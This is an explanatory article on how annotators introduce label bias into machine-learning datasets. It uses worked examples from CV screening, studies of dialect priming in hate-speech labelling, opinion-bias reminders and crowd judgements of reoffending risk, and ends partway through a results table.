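# Reducing bias in dataset annotation: annotator awareness, fewer classes and diverse annotator pools

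## How labelling introduces discrimination, and the advice for preventing it

Annotators are people who label data, such as texts or images, so that developers can use it to train or test a machine-learning model. If annotators tend to judge one group of people more harshly than another, the data will contain label bias, which is systematic error that affects one group more than another. A model trained on this data learns to imitate the labels, including their bias. The advice in practical handbooks for preventing this includes making annotators aware of the pitfalls, limiting the task and the number of categories so that people can follow the instructions, and recruiting annotators from different backgrounds.

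One such handbook is *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) from AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI. Its contributors come from companies and public agencies. In the chapter on ethics, Andreas Horndahl of the Swedish Public Employment Service illustrates the problem with an organisation that wants software to evaluate a large number of CVs and cover letters.

### Sorting CVs

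To build the software, the organisation first has people, called annotators, read a batch of applications and label each one by its quality and relevance. Suppose the labels they can choose from, called classes, are "good" and "not good". The annotators also receive annotation guidelines, which are written instructions that define the task and its classes and give examples.

Guidelines never cover every case. Stollenwerk's handbook gives the example of a review by a customer whose brother thought a dishwasher was the best ever, but who disagrees. An annotator could defend "negative", since that is the reviewer's own opinion, or "neutral", since the text contains both views. The handbook's template for guidelines settles this case with a rule that mixed reviews count as neutral. A CV leaves far more open, such as how much a two-year break or a degree from an unfamiliar university should count.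 Where the guidelines give no answer, annotators use their own judgement.

In Horndahl's imaginary scenario, which includes no figures, some annotators unintentionally link foreign surnames to less favourable outcomes, while others treat an applicant's choice of words as a bad sign without any basis. In a real project, it would be hard to work out afterwards what had happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which proposes a stricter method of annotation, points out that annotators do not normally record which guideline they used for each label. A rejected CV therefore looks the same in the data whether the reason was a missing qualification or a surname.

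Several annotators often label the same document, so the project needs a way to combine their labels into one, called aggregation. The handbook describes a procedure in which two annotators label each document separately and the whole group discusses the conflicts. Voting is more common. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those where aggregation applied, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% reported that skilled annotators decided each case by hand, and 46% did not make their method clear.

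### The Ombudsman's four risks

Horndahl takes the link between data and discrimination from the Swedish Equality Ombudsman, the agency that supervises compliance with the country's discrimination law. In a 2022 report on public agencies' use of AI, the Ombudsman named four ways in which deficient data can create a risk of discrimination:

- A. Necessary data is missing.
- B. The data does not reflect actual conditions, because bias influenced its collection.
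- C. The data reflects historical discrimination and reproduces it.
- D. Someone interprets the data in a way that leads to a risk of discrimination.

eSam's *Juridik vid användning av AI* (2022), a legal checklist from a cooperation between Swedish public agencies, repeats the same four and adds that a lack of transparency can keep discrimination from coming to light.

Annotators fall under D, since labelling is interpretation. All four can occur in the CV project. Too few applications from people with foreign surnames would be a case of A, and a skewed way of gathering applications would be a case of B. If the organisation skipped annotation and used its own past hiring decisions as labels, that would be a case of C. Better sampling can help with A and B, but it doesn't stop an annotator from marking down an applicant because of their surname.

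Bias in labels can also originate outside the individual annotator. In *Bias in, Bias out*, Cui, Huang and Adel (2025) distinguish bias from the instructions, from the annotators, and from a mismatch of culture or context, and they stress that a single skewed label often has more than one of these origins. Guidelines that reward "professional language" without defining it would invite the judgements about phrasing that Horndahl describes.

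### Why the test set does not reveal the error

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, one with Swedish surnames and one with foreign surnames, and each group contains 50 good applicants. The annotators label everyone correctly except that they reject a fifth of the good applicants with foreign surnames. They therefore label 50 applicants as good in the group with Swedish surnames and 40 in the other.

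Developers usually check a model on a test set, a portion of the labelled data that they keep out of training. Suppose the test set has the same make-up and the same people labelled it. Compare a model that has learned the annotators' habit exactly with one that judges all 200 applicants correctly:

| Model | Accuracy against the annotators' labels | Accuracy against applicants' real quality |
|---|---|---|
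| Copies the annotators | 100% | 95% |
| Judges everyone correctly | 95% | 100% |

The discriminating model, which copies the labels, scores higher on the test than the correct model. A fairness check that relies on the same labels is also unreliable, and can even make the correct model look biased. It would find that the discriminating model makes no errors in either group. The correct model would appear to accept 10 of 60 unsuitable applicants with foreign surnames and none of the 50 with Swedish surnames, so an auditor could conclude that it favours foreigners.

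The auditor would see the gap between 50 and 40 but could not tell from the labels whether it came from the applicants or the annotators. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this problem formally with two functions, one that gives the true, unbiased label for each case and a biased one that generated the labels in the dataset. Developers generally have access only to the second. The paper proposes a way to correct for the difference during training, but such methods need assumptions about how the true labels are distributed in each group. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) cautions that these assumptions may not hold in every case. It also notes that many popular fairness metrics treat the labels in the evaluation set as true, and that papers often acknowledge the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Measuring it requires an outside source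 of truth, which for CVs might be a second assessment by people who cannot see the names.

Discrimination also risks becoming more uniform and systematic if a few models dominate recruitment, even if each model discriminates less than a person would. Larsson and White (2023) note in *AI och risker för diskriminering i arbetslivet*, a report on AI in working life for the Ombudsman, that discrimination by human decision-makers varies with the person and the situation. An applicant whom one recruiter rejects because of a surname may succeed with the next, but that chance shrinks when both use the same model.

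### Random error and shared error

Whether more annotators would solve this depends on the kind of error. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) distinguishes wrong labels that come from fatigue or lack of focus from those that come from an annotator's position in society, such as age, education or first language. Tired annotators mislabel different CVs, so additional annotators can correct their errors, but annotators with a common background may well mislabel the same ones.

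In an example of the first kind, five annotators each judge a good applicant wrongly 20% of the time, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong. The probability of exactly three wrong votes is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512, that of four is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064, and that of five is 0.2⁵ = 0.0003, which add up to about 5.8%. Of the 50 good applicants with foreign surnames, a single annotator would reject 10 on average, and the majority vote would reject about 3.

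If all five annotators share the error, so that the same 10 surnames put them off, all five vote against each of those 10 applicants. Adding a hundred more annotators with the same habit would not change the result. Voting can even increase the error rate. If a certain kind of CV misleads each annotator 60% of the time, a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time, because voting strengthens whatever tendency most annotators have.

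Klie and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes equally reliable annotators whose errors are uniformly random. More elaborate methods drop that assumption. The best known, the Dawid–Skene model, estimates how often each annotator confuses one class with another and weights their labels accordingly. But without known correct labels, it can only compare annotators with each other, so it cannot detect a habit they all share. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2023), an experimental analysis of such aggregation methods, found similar flaws in each of them, and fairness-aware learning algorithms did not remove the problem afterwards. It also found that a crowd worker can be both accurate and biased. In the CV example, annotators who wrongly reject 10 people out of 200 are still 95% accurate and would pass most quality checks.

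### What agreement measures

Projects commonly judge their labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage flatters them, because some agreement comes about by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each accept 10 of the same 100 CVs, and 5 of their choices overlap. They agree on 5 acceptances and 85 rejections, or 90% of the CVs. If each had accepted a tenth of the CVs at random, they would both accept a given CV with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both reject it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Cohen's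 kappa compares two annotators; Fleiss's kappa is a similar measure for larger groups. Researchers have proposed various cut-offs for a "good" kappa, but Klie and colleagues call these arbitrary.

Stollenwerk treats high agreement as a proxy for high data quality. This is reasonable for random error, since careless annotators rarely agree. But high agreement alone is almost useless as evidence about discrimination, because two annotators who reject the same 10 good applicants and agree on everyone else have a kappa of 1. An intervention that raises kappa may have made the labels fairer or made the annotators more consistent in the same unfairness.

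### One prescribed reading or many views

The example so far assumes that each applicant really is good or not good, but for many labelling tasks it is doubtful that such a true answer exists. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset creators should choose between two aims. Prescriptive annotation asks annotators to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, and discourages their own opinions. It suits a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views and treats the result as a detailed survey. It suits a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ.

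They illustrated the contrast with an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition. Kappa was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. The control group's raw agreement was 72.5% despite its low kappa, which shows how much of raw agreement chance can account for. Asking annotators to apply criteria evidently does little for agreement unless they also get detailed guidelines. The experiment measured only agreement, not whether the guidelines made the labels fairer to anyone.

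What counts as an error depends on the aim. When annotators disagree under a prescriptive scheme, someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work, and the project can correct either. Under a descriptive scheme, disagreement may be a slip or a sincere difference of opinion, and the labels alone do not show which. Majority voting defeats the purpose of a descriptive scheme because it discards minority beliefs. A descriptive dataset also needs many annotators per item to represent any population. Röttger and colleagues mention one with 641 annotators that covered just 15 examples.

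The CV project should be prescriptive, because the employer wants one standard for everybody and an aversion to foreign surnames is a mistake. But prescription has its own risk, because whoever decides which belief goes into the guidelines may overlook the views of people who had no part in writing them.

### The handbook's recommendations

Horndahl writes that the best way to avoid bias depends on the dataset and the application, but gives some general advice. One recommendation is to raise awareness among annotators that their interpretations may contribute to bias or discrimination. The guidelines can help by highlighting potential pitfalls and giving examples of how to interpret the data. For the CV project, they could include a warning about surnames with two or three worked cases. This is the chapter's most direct advice for preventing an error that annotators share, provided that whoever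 writes the warning has thought of that error.

"Narrowing the problem scope" means giving a project a clear, limited task. Horndahl argues that trying to solve too many problems at once leads to a complicated set of classes, and so to guidelines that annotators find hard to follow. (Elsewhere the handbook explains how to drop or merge troublesome classes.) A narrower scope is also said to make it easier to ensure that the model performs well. This argument is mainly about consistency, which is a goal of prescriptive annotation. It relates to discrimination indirectly, because clearer rules leave less room for personal judgement.

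"Considering multiple opinions" means involving people who differ in characteristics such as gender, age, experience and culture, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem. A descriptive project needs a varied annotator pool (the whole group of people recruited to label the data) because the dataset is meant to record their differences. Röttger and colleagues also recommend diverse annotators for prescriptive projects, where they can expose gaps and habits that a uniform group would miss. Much of the benefit then depends on how the labels are combined. If three of five annotators share the aversion to foreign surnames, a majority vote overrides the two who do not, whereas the group discussion that the handbook describes at least lets them object.

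Two further pieces of advice, to know one's data and to correct a model after release, concern the project's managers more than its annotators. Horndahl cites two general books for the whole list, Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* and Ulrika Jägare's *Operating AI*, but no experiments. The chapter gives no estimate of how much any of the measures would narrow a gap like the one between 50 and 40.

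## Telling annotators the dialect of a tweet: the 2019 experiment

The best-known experiment on making annotators aware of a possible bias concerns tweets in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that is common among African Americans but not limited to them. Some everyday AAE expressions look like insults to people who don't speak it. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran both sentences through Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, and got a toxicity score of 95% for the first and 6% for the second. Perspective was trained on labels from crowd workers who saw only the text of each comment.

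To see whether annotators' labels could be the source of such errors, the team examined two Twitter datasets that researchers often use to train detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The more likely a tweet was to be in AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first dataset (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the first dataset and 0.14 in the second.

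Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its false positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that it wrongly flagged. They compared AAE with "white-aligned" English, which uses vocabulary typical of white Americans:

| Training data | Wrongly flagged as | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

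The problem did not show in the first classifier's accuracy, because it matched the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) explain in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* how this can happen. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic, so a classifier that flagged all of them would have been 97% accurate. Only 49 AAE tweets were labelled harmless. The 46.3% probably rests on a similarly small number, so its exact size is uncertain. In the second dataset, annotators had labelled 71% of AAE test tweets as toxic, which leaves a larger share of harmless tweets to measure.

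"Harmless" here means the annotators called the tweet harmless. The classifier's false positives are in addition to any errors the annotators had already made, so Xia and colleagues treat the published rates as lower bounds.

### How a model inferred the dialect

Twitter accounts do not usually state the user's race or dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from about 60 million tweets with known locations in the United States. Blodgett's team matched each location with census data on the race and ethnicity of its residents, and the model learned which words went with which population. It estimates how much of the language in a new tweet is African American, Hispanic, Asian or white-aligned. For comparisons between groups, Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as African American English if its African American estimate was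 above 80%.

This risks being circular. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that the words that mark a tweet as AAE may be the same words that annotators associate with abuse. Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations without the tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time. The correlations held except for the "hateful" class in the second dataset, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many AAE speakers use casually.

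A better check avoids the dialect model. Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race. On average, the first classifier gave tweets by African American users a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects. Interpreting the gap as bias requires assuming that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average. The team states this assumption but does not test it.

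Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern with simpler classifiers, which they trained on five Twitter datasets, including the two above. They applied each classifier to tweets by people who mostly used black-aligned or white-aligned language. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier put a significantly larger share of the black-aligned tweets in a negative class. The classifier trained on the first dataset, which two of the three researchers had helped create, labelled 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned ones.

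They then compared only tweets that contained the "-a" form of the n-word. The ratio for "offensive" fell from 2.65 to 1.20, and the difference for "hate speech" reversed, with 57.8% of black-aligned and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets labelled as hate speech. Much of the original disparity therefore seems to come from a few common words. Some of it remained, though. Among tweets containing "b\*tch", the classifier trained on the second dataset labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned ones and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

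### The experiment

According to Davidson and colleagues, the instructions for the first dataset already told annotators to judge the whole tweet and its context rather than decide based on particular words, however offensive. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether this helped, but it clearly did not remove the association with AAE.

Sap and colleagues tried something more specific, called priming, which means showing annotators information that steers what they consider. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with a mix of dialects and original labels, and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label them again. Each tweet received five annotations, and each condition had its own workers:

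- Control (110 workers): the tweet appeared without further information.
- Dialect priming (143 workers): a line below the tweet gave the dialect that an "AI system" had inferred, such as African American English.
- Race priming (81 workers): a line above the tweet gave the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect.

Everyone answered two questions, with "yes", "maybe" or "no": whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For the AAE tweets, the answers were:

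| Question | Condition | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| | Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| | Race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you | Control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| | Dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| | Race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

To test the differences, the team counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The control group's mean for "offensive to anyone" was therefore 0.425 + 0.5 × 0.251, or about 0.55. The mean was 0.44 in both primed groups, and both differences from the control group were statistically significant. Workers in the race condition said "yes" less often than those in the dialect condition but "maybe" more often, so the two groups' means were equal.

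For "offensive to you", race priming also significantly lowered the mean, from 0.33 to 0.25. The dialect group's mean works out at about 0.30, which was not significantly different from 0.33. Learning the dialect apparently changed what workers expected other people to find offensive more than their own reactions.

Even in the race condition, 30.1% of answers were that the tweet could offend someone. Xia and colleagues later overstated the result by writing that annotators with proper information about dialect and race do not mark such tweets as abusive.

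### What the primed workers read

Besides a label, workers in the primed groups received instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, that described certain words as usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The two examples given were the "-a" form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass", both described as harmless in AAE or, in the race version, when Black people say them. The race version also contained a table of example posts with answers. Examples included a Black author's post about getting their "black ass" handed to them in a basketball game, which counted as not toxic, and a white author's "You are a MORON", which counted as toxic.

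This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the advice in Stollenwerk's handbook to point out pitfalls and give examples of how to interpret the data. But it combines two treatments, because the workers learned both the likely dialect or race and a rule that treated two very common expressions as inoffensive. A fourth group that received only the rule would have shown how much each part contributed. If most of the effect came from the rule, a project could add it to its guidelines without guessing anybody's race.

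The rule also fits awkwardly with the "offensive to you" question, which asks for a personal opinion. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, it puts a prescriptive instruction before a descriptive question. The race version also opened with a warning that workers might get fewer tasks in future if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Workers who then read that certain words are harmless could take this as a hint about the answers the researchers wanted. The appendix omits the control group's full instructions, so it is unclear whether those workers saw the same warning.

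### Whether the labels became fairer

The experiment shows that annotators label the same tweets differently when the instructions change. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites this result as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation and not in the text. It is harder to establish whether the new labels discriminate less.

The sample included tweets in other dialects, but Sap and colleagues report the effect of priming only for AAE. This doesn't show whether priming reduced discrimination, which is a difference between groups. If priming made workers 10 points less likely to flag AAE tweets, the gap narrowed if their treatment of other tweets didn't change, but if they became equally lenient about all tweets, the gap stayed the same and the dataset only became more permissive.

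The experiment also had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive. Without one, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop in "yes" answers came from workers no longer misunderstanding harmless tweets and how much came from workers excusing real abuse, whose targets may themselves be African American. If a panel of AAE speakers had judged the tweets beforehand, the researchers could have counted both kinds of change.

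Sap and colleagues mention that people who want to avoid seeming prejudiced may answer differently. A worker with this motive might answer "no" for any tweet by a Black author, whatever it contains. This motive is most plausible in the race condition, where the screen named the author's likely race, and it could explain why only this condition changed the answers about personal offence.

About 75% of the workers were white, which the team also lists as a limitation. A different mix might not have changed the result, since white and Black annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE tweets. A more basic concern is that workers could complete as many tasks as they liked, so a few very active people may have supplied many of the answers in a condition. The paper reports ordinary t-tests with no adjustment for repeated answers by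 the same person, and it does not mention random assignment. A difference of 0.11 may well remain significant after such an adjustment, but the results are probably less statistically significant than reported.

Finally, Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the primed labels, so the experiment does not show how far priming would reduce a false positive rate like the 46.3% above. Priming shifted individual answers, but a classifier usually learns from one label per tweet. Many majority labels would change if the shift occurred on tweets where the five annotators were already split, but few would if it was spread over tweets that nearly everyone considered offensive.

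### Later tests of the same idea

No direct replication seems to have followed. The closest attempt to carry the idea through to a trained model, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), replaced the human annotators with software. The researchers gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate AAE tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. Training on the new labels reduced dialect bias more than the other methods they tested, which adjust the training and leave the labels alone. This result supports correcting labels, but it is little evidence about whether priming people works. The method could also relabel an abusive tweet as harmless if the translation softened a real insult.

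Other researchers have given human annotators information about a post's author, though not about AAE. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets in which non-binary users used slurs in ways that did not seem derogatory, and turned them into 109 templates that could be filled with different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged the resulting posts twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the posts as harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

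That effect is far larger than the one in the 2019 experiment, but the guidelines produced part of it. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to authors from outside the group, so the annotators were following a rule about identity as well as expressing their own views.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked a similar question without such a definition. Their 21 annotators, recruited through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers, each judged 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. For each post, they said whether a moderation system should report it if the author was a member of the community, and if the author was an outsider. They tended to want fewer reports when they assumed the author was a member for the slurs against Black and gay people, but not for "b\*tch".

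Agreement was very low under either assumption. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle missing answers, never exceeded 0.25 on these questions. Even with the same information about the author, two members of the same community could read a post in opposite ways. One tweet seemed to be about Beyoncé to one person and nonsensical to another. Chance and colleagues attributed this difference to cultural background.

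A larger study randomly varied the identity of each post's author. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) used answers from 1,854 people as a benchmark for AI models. Each participant read a content policy, saw 15 pairs of simulated posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate the policy (Davidson, 2025, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*). The posts also varied in slurs, swearing, topic and popularity. In a related preprint, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging reclaimed slurs, as the human participants did. This suggests that ordinary participants recognise the norm behind the 2019 instructions when they can see who is speaking.

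### Objections to showing an author's race

Telling annotators the dialect of a tweet is meant to reduce discrimination by drawing their attention to race, whereas the sensible remedy in the CV example was a second assessment by people who cannot see the names. The remedies differ because dialect affects what a sentence means, while a surname has no bearing on how good an applicant is. An annotator who does not know that "his ass" can mean "him" has misread the tweet, and hiding the dialect would not help.

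The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) raises the more practical objection that priming can sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. A worker who associates Black people with aggression might judge a tweet more harshly after learning that its author is probably Black. Primed workers in the 2019 experiment judged tweets less harshly on average, but some may have become harsher.

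Some evidence goes against a general effect of this kind. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Feezell, Conroy and colleagues showed 2,500 US adults four inflammatory posts that did not break common platform rules, and varied the author's race and gender through names and photographs. Participants were no more likely to report posts by Black authors than posts in a control condition that did not identify the author, and sharing the author's race made no difference. None of the posts was in AAE or contained a reclaimed slur, so the result does not contradict the priming experiment, but it suggests that an author's race has little influence on people's judgements when it does not change the meaning of the words.

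Another problem is that the information may be wrong. In the data from Twitter users who had stated their race, the dialect estimate correlated with being African American at only r = 0.21. Many African Americans do not write in AAE on Twitter, and some people who do are not African American. The primed workers could tick a box if the AI's guess seemed wrong, but the paper does not report how often they did so. Errors in either direction could do harm. Dorn and colleagues' results show that annotators readily condemn a post when they believe an outsider wrote it, so an AAE speaker whom the software mistakes for an outsider could be worse off than with no label. With dialect priming, annotators can at least check the label by reading the tweet.

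Davidson and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a white user writes the same words, using the "-a" form of the n-word as their example. Critics of the first dataset had argued that nobody should label the word offensive, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues agree that African Americans should not face penalties for using it, but ask what should happen if a white user directs it at a Black user. They conclude that no single definition of abuse can work in every context, and that the field has not agreed on how to build detectors that account for context.

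Priming does not solve this problem, because most detectors take only the text as input. In the 2019 experiment, the "likely" race came from the words of the tweet, so a white user who wrote in the same way would have received the same tag and the same leniency. If a project showed annotators the author's actual race instead, two identical tweets could receive different labels, and a text-only detector could not distinguish them.

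## Warning annotators about their own opinions

Dialect priming gives annotators information about the text they are judging. Other awareness measures remind them that their own opinions may influence their labels. To test such a reminder, researchers first need a way to measure that influence.

### Measuring the influence of opinions

Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018), in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, proposed a method for a task in which annotators label statements as "biased" or "neutral". They chose ten controversial topics, including abortion, capital punishment and feminism. Each topic has one main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated statements from existing datasets, two supporting the main statement and two opposing it.

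Annotators first label the opinionated statements. The guidelines explain the difference between biased and neutral wording and give several examples of each. Annotators can answer "I don't know". They then rate their agreement with each main statement on a five-point scale. Hube and colleagues expected annotators to call a statement neutral more often if they agreed with it. For example, someone who wants abortion to be illegal might see nothing biased in a sentence that calls it murder.

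This is what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, so a label that follows the annotator's opinion instead of the guidelines is an error. Including statements from both sides helps to distinguish this error from general strictness. An annotator who supports legal abortion and labels only the two statements opposing it biased has probably been influenced by their opinion, while one who labels all four biased is strict but treats both sides alike. Hube and colleagues cite an earlier study of political statements in which conservative annotators saw more bias than moderates did at both ends of the political spectrum, which looks more like strictness than partisanship.

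### What the reminders achieved

In 2019, Hube and colleagues followed this proposal with a full experiment. As they expected, annotators were more likely to label a statement neutral if its stance matched their own, according to Gemalmaz and Yin's *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2021). *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) attributes the biased labels to annotators with strong opinions.

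The team then tried to reduce the effect by asking annotators to consider how other people would judge the statement, or by reminding them not to bring their own possible biases into the task. They also tried a personalised version of the reminder. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Trustworthy Human Computation*, a survey of research on crowd work, that making people aware of possible biases effectively reduced them. Gemalmaz and Yin also call the awareness measures effective. Neither source gives the size of the reduction or compares the personalised reminder with the general one.

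This is encouraging for the advice in Stollenwerk's handbook to raise awareness among annotators, but this kind of bias is unusually easy to notice. People generally know what they think about abortion, so they can act on a reminder to set that opinion aside. An annotator in the CV project who unknowingly marks down foreign surnames may assume the same reminder is meant for somebody else. The experiment also measured unequal treatment of viewpoints, which is not necessarily unequal treatment of groups of people.

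The influence of opinions is easier to detect in some settings than in others. Gemalmaz and Yin asked 110 annotators in the United States to label 12 statements about gun control as "factual" or "opinion", whether or not they agreed with them. A separate group of 47 people judged whether a liberal or a conservative would be more likely to use each statement in a debate. Using a method similar to that of the 2019 experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin calculated a bias score from each annotator's mistakes. Mistakes that favoured liberal statements, such as calling a liberal opinion factual, raised the score, and mistakes that favoured conservative statements lowered it.

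Liberal annotators scored 0.18 on average and conservative annotators −0.12, a difference in the expected direction. But the correlation between political stance and score was only −0.086 and not statistically significant. It was larger and significant for some subsets of the statements. With only 12 statements, each score depends on a few mistakes, so this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

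Instead of warning annotators, Gemalmaz and Yin tried to correct for their opinions during aggregation. Their model gives the probability that an annotator labels a statement "factual" as

P(factual) = e^(−a[(1 − p)(s − c)² + pz])

Here c is the annotator's political position and s is the statement's, both from 0 (very liberal) to 1 (very conservative). The true label z is 0 for a factual statement and 1 for an opinion, a adjusts how readily all annotators answer "factual", and p describes how well the annotator resists their own views. For example, if a is 1 and p is 0, a very liberal annotator (c = 0) labels a very liberal statement factual with probability 1 and a very conservative one factual with probability 0.37, regardless of the true label. If p is 1 instead, politics has no effect, and the annotator labels a factual statement factual with probability 1 and an opinion factual with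 probability 0.37.

An algorithm estimates all these values together from the labels. On the gun control data, it recovered the correct labels more accurately than the standard aggregation methods Gemalmaz and Yin compared it with. In simulations, its advantage was largest when annotators were strongly biased and politically dispersed or polarised. This makes sense because the method infers annotators' leanings from their disagreements. If all annotators leaned the same way, it would have little to learn from, as would the Dawid–Skene model.

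In a 2020 experiment by Xiaoni Duan, Chien-Ju Ho and Ming Yin, having annotators with different views work together on the same task did not necessarily reduce their bias. Gemalmaz and Yin cite this experiment, as do Kashima and colleagues.

### Seven ways to ask about reoffending

In a later, larger experiment, the same three researchers showed crowd workers short profiles of real criminal defendants and asked how likely each was to reoffend within two years (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022, *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*). Each profile gave the defendant's race, gender and age, the current charge and its severity, and the number of earlier charges. The researchers counted an estimate above 50% as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They knew whether each defendant had reoffended, so they could check predictions against an outside standard, which the dialect experiment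 lacked.

They randomly assigned participants to one of seven task designs. The control group only gave an estimate. In five designs, participants gave a first estimate, went through an extra step and then gave a final one. In the last design, they learned after each estimate whether the defendant had reoffended. Only two designs specifically targeted racial bias. In one, called counterfactual thinking, participants estimated the risk for a fictional defendant who was identical except for race. In the other, they saw the prediction of a machine-learning model that the researchers had trained to have similar false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

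The first experiment had 949 participants and used a set of profiles in which Black and white defendants had reoffended at almost the same rate. On 20 ordinary cases, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy or to the gap between the races. The control group predicted reoffending only 1.3 percentage points more often for Black defendants, so there was little gap to reduce. A second experiment with 910 participants used profiles in which Black defendants had reoffended more often than white defendants, and the designs again had no significant effect on fairness.

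The designs did change how strict people were. In the first experiment, participants who had to spend at least 15 more seconds on a case and those who saw the model's prediction both predicted reoffending significantly less often than the control group. An intervention can therefore make judgements more lenient overall without making them fairer, as may have happened in the dialect experiment.

Duan and colleagues also included cases on which they expected bias. In an earlier study, ten Black and ten white participants had judged each profile. On 17 of the 1,000 profiles, the share of participants who predicted reoffending differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two groups, and in each of these cases people were harsher on defendants of the other race. Each participant in the new experiment judged eight such "extreme" cases, and most participants were white.

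The results depended on the kind of participant. Everyone had taken a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people tend to answer quickly or stop to think, and the researchers divided participants at the median score. The table shows how much more often each half predicted reoffending for Black than for white defendants on the extreme cases, in percentage points:

| Design | Extra step | Quick participants | Reflective participants |
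|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 5.0 | 24.6 |
| Competing hypothesis | Look for evidence for the opposite prediction | 10.2 | 24.6 |
| Counterfactual thinking | Judge the same profile with the opposite race | 4.9 | 23.7 |
| Rethink | Spend at least 15 more seconds on the case | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Peer feedback | See how earlier participants judged the case | 6.9 | 29.9 |
| Model feedback | See the fair model's prediction | −3.0 | 6.5 |
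| Ground truth | Learn whether the defendant reoffended | 2.0 | 19.2 |

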